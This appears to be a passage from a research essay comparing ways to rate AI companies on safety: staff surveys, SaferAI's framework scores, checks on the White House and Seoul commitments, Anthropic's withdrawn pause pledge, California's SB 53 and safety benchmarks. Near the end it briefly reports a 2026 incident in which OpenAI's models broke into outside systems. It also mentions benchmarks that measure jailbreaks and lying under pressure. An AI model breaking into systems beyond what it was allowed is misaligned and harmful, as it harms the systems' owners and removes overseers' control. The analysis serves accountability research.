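Some employees clearly see things that outsiders can't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, from more than two dozen sources, that employees have serious fears about models the public has never used. A rater who waits for a system card would learn about those models much later, if at all. But many employees of Google or Meta have no contact with frontier AI, and a salesperson at Anthropic may know little about how its testers work. A survey would need to choose the right teams and include the nuclear study's "no opportunity to observe" option.

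Few employees have worked at more than one AI company. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Nolan describes, worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, staff at the two companies would judge identical testing by different standards, and Anthropic could get the lower score because its staff expect more.

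Fear of speaking is a more serious problem. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticize it or lose equity they had already earned. The company quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, an employee who refused to sign, risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a more ordinary fear, that raising a safety concern in a meeting will damage one's reputation.

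Anonymity would help with both fears, since people who stay silent in front of colleagues might still answer a private questionnaire honestly. But it wouldn't remove their financial interest, because employees who own shares could lose money if their company's published score were bad. Nuclear workers also had reasons to protect their employer, but AI workers' incentives differ between companies, which could distort a ranking. An Anthropic employee's wealth may depend heavily on the company's reputation for safety, while a Google employee's shares depend mostly on Google's other businesses. Employees who want tougher regulation have a motive to exaggerate problems instead.

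The staff opinions that are public come from people who chose to speak. An open letter in July 2026 called for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories from companies building frontier models, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. This shows that many employees have views and will share them. However, the number of signatures from each company is a poor measure of its safety, because it also depends on how risky it is for staff to speak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter himself, so signing carried little risk for his staff. Employees at another company may never criticize it in public because doing so is dangerous.

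AIWI has tried to do better with an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how their company handles concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about where they work. To discourage impostors, the survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, an apparent inconsistency that nervous employees might well notice. It plans to publish a report.

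AIWI also tells respondents that it does not compare or rank companies, so they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This is sensible, because staff would have a reason to shade their answers if the survey affected grades. But it also means that raters can't use the survey to grade companies.

A rater that wanted something closer to the nuclear study would need the companies' help. In that study, the plants handed over their staff lists, and the survey team asked senior managers to encourage people to take part. AI companies could do the same for an outside organization that kept the individual answers and published only averages. Even then, nobody could check the results statistically for a long time, because there are too few companies. With nine, a correlation between survey scores and some measure of performance would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant,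 and the highest in the table above is 0.45. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues cite, had the same problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction but were not significant. The case for surveying AI companies' staff will therefore rest mostly on evidence from other industries.

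## Scores for published safety frameworks

Anyone can read a company's published safety framework, whereas a staff survey needs the company's help. SaferAI has reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives each company a percentage based only on the wording of its framework. This rating is almost purely commitment-based, so it is useful for judging how much outsiders can learn from promises.

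### How SaferAI scores a framework

People have been scoring these policies since at least October 2023. That month, days before an international AI safety summit in Britain, researchers from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and elsewhere scored six companies' policies against a list of good practices that the British government had just published. The companies had written the policies at the government's request. SaferAI's first ratings followed in October 2024.

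SaferAI now uses a more demanding standard. Its 65 criteria come from a proposal by its founder, Siméon Campos, and others, who adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the score:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which test results trigger which safeguards.
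- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. This is a reasonable check, though weaker than having two people score every framework independently and comparing the results. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, SaferAI published its reasoning, any relevant quotations and suggested improvements. The explanations total more than 100,000 words and cover more than 100 pages of frameworks.

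The twelve companies are those that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and then published one. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made the same promise but published no framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised one. None of these eight has a score, so Cohere, a Canadian company with a weak framework, comes last in a table that omits Mistral.

### One criterion from checklist to score

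A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues' ideal example is a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage in a year. A company that states such a limit in advance can't easily decide later that whatever risk it is running is acceptable.

A company can meet the first criterion by describing in words a limit for each type of risk, such as a scenario it will not allow. Meta got 75%, the best mark, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud. It lost marks because it didn't define "widespread". xAI got 50% for giving figures (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), which covered misuse of its models but not loss of control over them. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining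 it.

Two further criteria ask for probabilities. No company gave any, but Meta still got 10% on one of them for hoping that its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". That is generous. The three criteria together make up 80% of the risk tolerance score, and the process for setting the limit, on which Meta got nothing, makes up the other 20%. Meta's score is therefore

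0.8 × (75 + 10 + 0)/3 + 0.2 × 0 = 22.7%,

the highest of the twelve. Risk tolerance is 35% of its dimension, and the dimension is a quarter of the total, so this adds 0.25 × 0.35 × 22.7 = 2.0 points to Meta's overall score.

### Low scores and a higher ceiling

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
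| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
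| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a standard that it calls aspirational, taken from industries with decades of practice. To show what is already feasible, SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best mark any company got on each criterion.

The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because every mark involves judgment and picking the highest of twelve tends to pick the ones where the scorer was generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark also went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 18% and 54%,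 so most companies could promise a good deal more than they do.

Some of the gaps are basic. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for unknown types of risk before release. The median score was 0% for having an executive risk officer and 6% for measures against loss of control.

SaferAI set the weights by its own judgment, and some are hard to defend. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion for committing not to interfere with what outside testers report. Such a commitment matters a lot because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a say over what the public learns from these tests, but the criterion makes up only 0.19% of the total score (0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.15). The criterion for a "strong tone from the top", which requires language showing commitment to managing risk, counts more than four times as much.

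G42, an Emirati technology company, ranks third with a score of 24%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a clear conflict of interest, though SaferAI discloses it. People who have worked on a document will probably understand its intended meaning more easily, and a framework drafted with a rater's help may use the rater's vocabulary. G42 did best in governance, scoring 90% for both its management risk committee and its annual external audits. Its overall score doesn't suggest extreme favoritism, and leaving G42 out would lower the 54% ceiling by only about 1.5 points. A cautious reader can therefore ignore G42's rank without losing much else.

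### Why SaferAI dropped system cards

For its first edition, SaferAI used all the public documents it could find, including system cards and research papers. It then switched to frameworks alone, mainly because the other documents may describe one-off work. In a 2022 paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find unexpected problems in its models. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or only tried it once.

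The other two reasons concern fairness. Large companies publish far more than small ones, so counting everything could reward volume. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

This made the rating more consistent but discarded much of its evidence about conduct. It also means that scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in the first edition, but the two editions used different evidence, so the lower scores don't show that either company became less careful. SaferAI says it will keep its current method fixed, which would make later changes in scores easier to interpret.

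### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts practices that frameworks don't cover, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two scales have little in common, so Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence. The main disagreement is that SaferAI rates the companies about level, while AI Lab Watch rates Google DeepMind far ahead.

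SaferAI published every mark, so anyone can work out where Meta's lead comes from. The table below shows the scores recalculated from the individual criteria. The last column shows how many points each area adds to or subtracts from Meta's overall lead.

| Area | Meta | Google DeepMind | Effect on Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks and justifying omissions | 18% | 43% | −2.5 |
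| Modeling how risks lead to harm | 41% | 13% | +2.7 |
| Risk tolerance | 23% | 4% | +1.7 |
| Danger thresholds for models | 25% | 21% | +0.2 |
| Standards that safeguards must meet | 15% | 38% | −1.1 |
| Showing that those standards are high enough | 25% | 50% | −0.8 |
| Commitment to pause if safeguards fall short | 50% | 10% | +1.3 |
| Safeguards | 15% | 30% | −1.9 |
| Monitoring | 24% | 24% | 0.0 |
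| Governance | 15% | 12% | +0.8 |

Meta leads Google DeepMind by only 0.4 points. Meta's framework has better descriptions of disasters and a better promise to stop, while Google DeepMind's covers more dangers and is stronger on safeguards. If SaferAI had given Meta 50% instead of 75% on one criterion, its risk tolerance stated in words, Meta would have lost 0.6 points and fallen behind.

The recalculated lead is smaller than the 0.75 points implied by the published dimension scores because SaferAI made an arithmetic error. Meta's three scores for danger thresholds are 50, 0 and 25%, with weights of 45, 45 and 10%, which gives 25%, but SaferAI reports 33%. In its summary of Google DeepMind, SaferAI also still praises three safety councils that the company had removed from its framework, according to another table in the paper. Neither error changes the ranking, and readers can find them only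 because SaferAI published so much of its work.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement with AI Lab Watch to what each rating measures. They credit Meta for explicit promises on risk modeling and monitoring, and criticize Google DeepMind for vague phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". That phrase is a poor example, because both companies got 50% on the criterion where it counted. Their general explanation is still convincing, because other ratings give credit for safety research and system cards, and Google DeepMind has less of an advantage when a rater ignores both. Google DeepMind came second in SaferAI's first edition, which counted them. OpenAI overtook it in the edition that scored only frameworks, although some companies had revised their frameworks between the two editions.

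The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar pattern. In its 2026 Index, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six domains. With letter grades converted to numbers, the gap is 1.4 for information sharing, 1.3 for current harms and 1.0 for risk assessment, but only 0.3 for safety frameworks, where the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators. With roughly the same criteria, the two raters reached roughly the same result, although they weren't grading identical texts because Meta had published a new framework by then.

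Meta's 21% and the other company's 20% are evidence that neither had promised very much, so readers should not take the one-point difference as a sign that Meta is more careful.

### What the scores miss

SaferAI admits that its method can underrate a company with strong internal practices but thin documents, and overrate one that has good documents but follows them poorly. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies are underrated or overrated. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), a review by independent experts, also warns that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed.

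News coverage can easily miss this distinction. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) took the July 2025 scores to mean that companies are "nowhere near having strong risk management practices". SaferAI's scale is easy to read the same way because it reserves 100% for cases where "implementation is exemplary", although the scorers looked only at what frameworks said about implementation.

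The scores also depend more on whether a company has made a promise than on whether the promise is good. A company can still score well if it sets a clear danger threshold that is far too high, or hires an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems. Judging quality would require internal documents and evidence that the safeguards work.

### The case for scoring promises anyway

SaferAI responds to the first of these errors by arguing that companies should publish the practices it looks for. A company that keeps a good internal rule secret can drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and nobody outside will know. If the rule is public, regulators, investors and journalists can hold the company to it. On this view, a careful but secretive company partly deserves its low score, because secrecy is itself a weakness.

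Changes to frameworks are the best evidence for this argument. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the final version had dropped the testing commitment and the draft's specific capability thresholds, and said only that xAI "may" notify the police. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI-accelerated research at roughly twice the 2020–2024 pace, but replaced it with a vaguer reference to "historical rates". Anthropic weakened its security standard on insider threats a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard.

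Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections, and a company can simplify a document while improving its practices. But outsiders could at least ask about the changes because the earlier wording was public. SaferAI lowered its marks because of several of them.

California can fine companies for violating their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little and to write "may" wherever they can. Scoring the frameworks also helps offset this incentive, because SaferAI deducts marks for both practices, though the reputational penalty is much weaker than a $1 million fine.

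The strongest objection is that firm promises can be bad ones. Nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on future models, and a company tied to an outdated rule may put its effort into compliance instead of the actual danger. Frameworks can also help a company develop its own thinking, and some vagueness is fine for that purpose. Stelling and colleagues accept this and conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability. They take no position on which purpose frameworks should serve, but the scoring favors accountability.

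In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, and published long explanations of why. SaferAI's score of 34% is for the previous version, which got 50% on the pause criterion. A zero on that criterion would lower Anthropic's score by 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. Whether the change made Anthropic any less safe depends on whether it would really have paused, which no one could have determined from the text of the old framework.

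## Checks on whether companies keep their promises

Researchers and campaigners have tried to check AI developers' promises by comparing them with what the companies later do. This has been difficult because companies do much of the relevant work in private and often change a promise before it is tested.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The government set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

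In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the government's text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For instance, the companies had committed to "protecting children", but the text doesn't define what would count as doing so.

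The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself explains a little of this 33.7-point gap, because the researchers relied largely on it when they gave credit for sharing information about risks, an indicator worth 3.3 points. The members also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have plenty of staff to write up what they do, so part of the gap may come from how much each company publishes.

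Most of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The count is 11 in the paper's text but 10 in its table of scores, because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems.

These zeros probably mean different things. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, since the details could help a thief. But a reward program works only if people know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one.

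Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed themselves, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and still score badly. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study is therefore a good record of which companies have shown that they kept their promises, but much weaker evidence of actual compliance.

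Some promises didn't apply to every company, and the scoring handled these cases inconsistently. Eight companies made no audio or image models but still got all 13 points for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Companies that mostly don't build models got no such credit for protecting model weights.

### The Seoul pledge

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organizations that made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, and four that joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below them. They were to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

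Anyone can check whether a framework exists. METR, a research group that tests AI models, keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that contains the same twelve frameworks SaferAI scored. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from the four that joined later. Inflection AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a framework.

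Publishing a document is only part of the pledge, though. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks as of December 2025, makes it possible to apply stricter tests:

| Test | Signatories that pass | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 12 | 60% |
| The framework also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 45% |
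| It also has conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Companies' record on the Seoul pledge therefore looks twice as good under the loosest test as under the strictest, and the strictest test is the closest to what the signatories agreed to.

A company's rating can also depend on whether the rater enforces deadlines. xAI had published only a draft of its framework by the deadline and finished it that August, so a rater who ignores dates would count its promise as kept rather than late.

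### Missing and late system cards

A framework usually contains further promises about each new model, and the system card is the natural place to check them. One of the clearest failures is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. Raters should decide in advance whether draft frameworks count, because xAI's was still a draft in July and the company could argue that it hadn't yet promised anything. That would be a poor excuse, since xAI had published the draft to show how it would meet the Seoul pledge.

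A published card can also leave out test results. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch noted in 2025 that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but didn't share what it found. Amazon did much the same with its Nova models.

Yes-or-no scoring doesn't distinguish late reports from timely ones. In the White House study, a report published months after a model's release received the same score as one published the same day, as long as it appeared by the end of 2024. Users need the information when they start using the model, so a better indicator would be the number of days between the model's release and the report's publication.

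### Weakened promises to pause

The promise to halt development would cost a company the most to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened theirs, and some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none promised to stop first, and they would stop only if several companies in several countries, including China, did so at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

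Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy:

- The thresholds for requiring stronger safeguards turned out to be unclear. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
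- Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped.
- One company may be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it.

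The new policy includes narrower promises to delay a very capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions hold. Outsiders will know even less, so they could hardly ever show that it had broken one of these promises. The policy also requires regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and a "roadmap" of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments.

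Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also describe Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. On balance they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will copy the withdrawal without adding the reports.

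Many outsiders who follow the matter closely were harsher and think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is too strong if nothing had yet triggered the pause. But Williams and Freund say that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. When a company benefits from people believing its promise is binding and later treats it as non-binding, they have good reason to discount its next promise.

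The policy has kept changing since February. The changelog lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. A change in April strengthened oversight by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports. In July, Anthropic loosened a promise it had made less than five months earlier. It now has to share the complete risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for the larger group, which is plausible in a fast-growing company. A rater should give Anthropic credit for publishing the differences between versions, which lets readers follow these changes.

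### How to score a changed promise

Suppose a rater has a list of ten good safety practices. Company A promises all ten and carries out eight. Company B promises two and carries out both. Company C promises nothing.

| Company | Promises | Kept | Broken | Kept, as a share of its promises | Kept, as a share of the list | Same, minus one for each broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
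| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |

A pure record of kept promises puts B ahead of A, although A does four times as much. Any company could get a perfect record by promising one easy thing. Dividing by the whole list fixes this, but then a broken promise costs no more than one the company never made. The last column adds a penalty. In general the score is

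(promises kept − p × promises broken) / 10,

where p is the size of the penalty. B overtakes A only if p is greater than 3, so a rater would have to think that each broken promise cancels out more than three kept ones.

Every company had signed the same text, so Wang and colleagues could use a fixed list they had not chosen themselves. When companies write their own promises, the rater has to write the list, so the result depends on the rater's views about good practice, as it does when the rater scores a framework's text.

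Now suppose that A deletes its two unkept promises just before the rater checks. Its behavior doesn't change, but its share of kept promises rises from 80% to 100% and its score with the penalty rises from 60% to 80%. To prevent this, a rater can save every old version of a company's promises and count a promise as broken if the company loosened it shortly before it would have applied. Under this rule, Anthropic's weakening of its security standard a week before it released Claude Opus 4 would count as a broken promise. Its withdrawal of the pause pledge would not, but Anthropic would lose all credit for that pledge from then on.

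Raters shouldn't penalize a company every time it rewrites a promise, because companies learn, and a framework written for the models of 2023 shouldn't bind them forever. A company should be able to tighten a promise without penalty. If it loosens one, it should at least lose the credit for that promise, and it should lose more if it gave no notice or reasons.

Promises that a company never made are also hard to score. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul pledge, so they haven't broken it, while Mistral and Z.ai signed it and didn't keep it. Mistral and Z.ai have given more reason to doubt their word, but none of the four had a framework. A single score has to give one of these facts more weight than the other. It would be clearer to report separately how many promises a company has made, what share it has kept and how many it has loosened.

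Finally, a kept promise is informative only if keeping it went against the company's interests. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. No company has publicly faced the choice of whether to honor a pledge to pause, so the evidence is most complete for the least important promises.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch combines promises and conduct in one score. He listed actions that he thought AI companies should take to avert catastrophe and scored each company on them. A critic of his first scorecard complained that it gave many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. The critic was also surprised that Microsoft got only 1% for risk assessment. Microsoft had signed the White House commitments, so the critic assumed it must be checking for the dangers they covered.

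The White House study supports the first complaint, which rejects the trust that the second relies on. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that Microsoft had tested its own models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their testing covered all the risks named in the commitments.

Stein-Perlman thought that a company could reasonably delay some safeguards until its models were dangerous enough to need them, and that a credible plan might deserve the points in that case. Another commenter wanted an exception for security, because a company could not fully convince others that it was able to protect its model weights unless it was already doing so. This exception seems right, since the weights could be stolen before the company carries out its plan.

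Stein-Perlman later redid the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% meant, and called it silly to score companies on guesswork. Stein-Perlman kept the numbers because he thought they conveyed a lot of real information and knew of no better alternative. A designer of the site added that readers can use them to see where companies differ most. This is a good use for the scores, even if 20% isn't exactly four times as good as 5%.

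Some of his most useful work doesn't include scores. In 2025 he examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that their models' abilities aren't too dangerous, and concluded that the reports mostly don't support those claims. For example, OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported. The company still judged that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, without saying what result would have put the model above it.

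He also found signs that companies tested too weakly, which makes a model look less capable than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated one of its results to allow the model several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. He picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

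OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all got full credit in the White House study for reporting safety evaluations, meaning they had kept that promise as the study defined it. A check on promises doesn't show whether the evaluations justified releasing the models.

### What California's law changes

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and allows fines if they break it.

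A complaint about OpenAI by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, is an early example of how these checks can work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September, contain no tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law, and says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It assessed the models under that older framework, but according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

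OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and the watchdog's complaint is only an allegation. But it is much more precise than most criticism of AI companies, because the Midas Project could compare two public documents from the same company. The law gives outsiders a reason to make such comparisons and the state a reason to settle them. An official finding that a company broke its framework would be better evidence for a rater than press reports.

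The law is a limited check on safety. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says of the companies that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided this complaint by promising less. The maximum fine is also tiny for these companies. It is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. And a company can follow its framework while something goes badly wrong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems.

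In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). If the case goes to trial, the evidence could show whether OpenAI's statements matched its conduct, which no rater has had the access to determine.

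How much SB 53 discourages ambitious promises will depend partly on how detailed companies' frameworks must be. The more detail California requires, the less a company can protect itself by being vague. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The report treats the required level of detail as a question California still has to settle.

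Companies have begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has a new framework alongside its older one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Raters who score only the better-known document may be scoring promises that the state can't enforce. They should read both, because a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may be one the company didn't want to risk a fine over.

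## Tests of models and records of incidents

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a model that helps people do harm, so raters also look at results, mainly standard tests of released models and records of incidents. In the AI Safety Index, these make up the five outcome indicators, all under current harms. Outsiders can collect much of this evidence without the company's help, which makes it a useful check on what companies write about themselves. But test scores and incident records also depend on things that have little to do with how careful a developer is.

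### What the four benchmark collections test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Index uses four collections of them:

- HELM Safety comes from Stanford. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Three of them (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam) try to get harmful answers out of a model. XSTest checks whether it still answers harmless requests that merely look harmful, and BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyping.
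- AIR-Bench contains 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, based on government regulations and company policies. Every prompt asks for something the model should refuse, and the score is the share it refuses.
- TrustLLM, the work of 45 research institutions, uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six tests into a "Risk Index" from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, they cover answering dangerous virology questions, giving in to jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behavior in text-based games.

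Staff at the Future of Life Institute retrieved these scores in May 2026. Meta is missing because its model had none.

| Company | Overall Index score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
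| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba Cloud's model leads HELM Safety, Z.ai's leads AIR-Bench, and Anthropic's leads the other two tests. Some of the tests barely separate the companies. On TrustLLM, seven of the eight score between 0.57 and 0.62. Stanford's AIMS Lab, in *SimpleSafetyTests*, lists the test of that name as saturated, meaning that too many models score near the top for it to be much use in comparing them. Five of the eight companies scored 0.98 or more on it.

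### Why Z.ai can lead AIR-Bench and get an F

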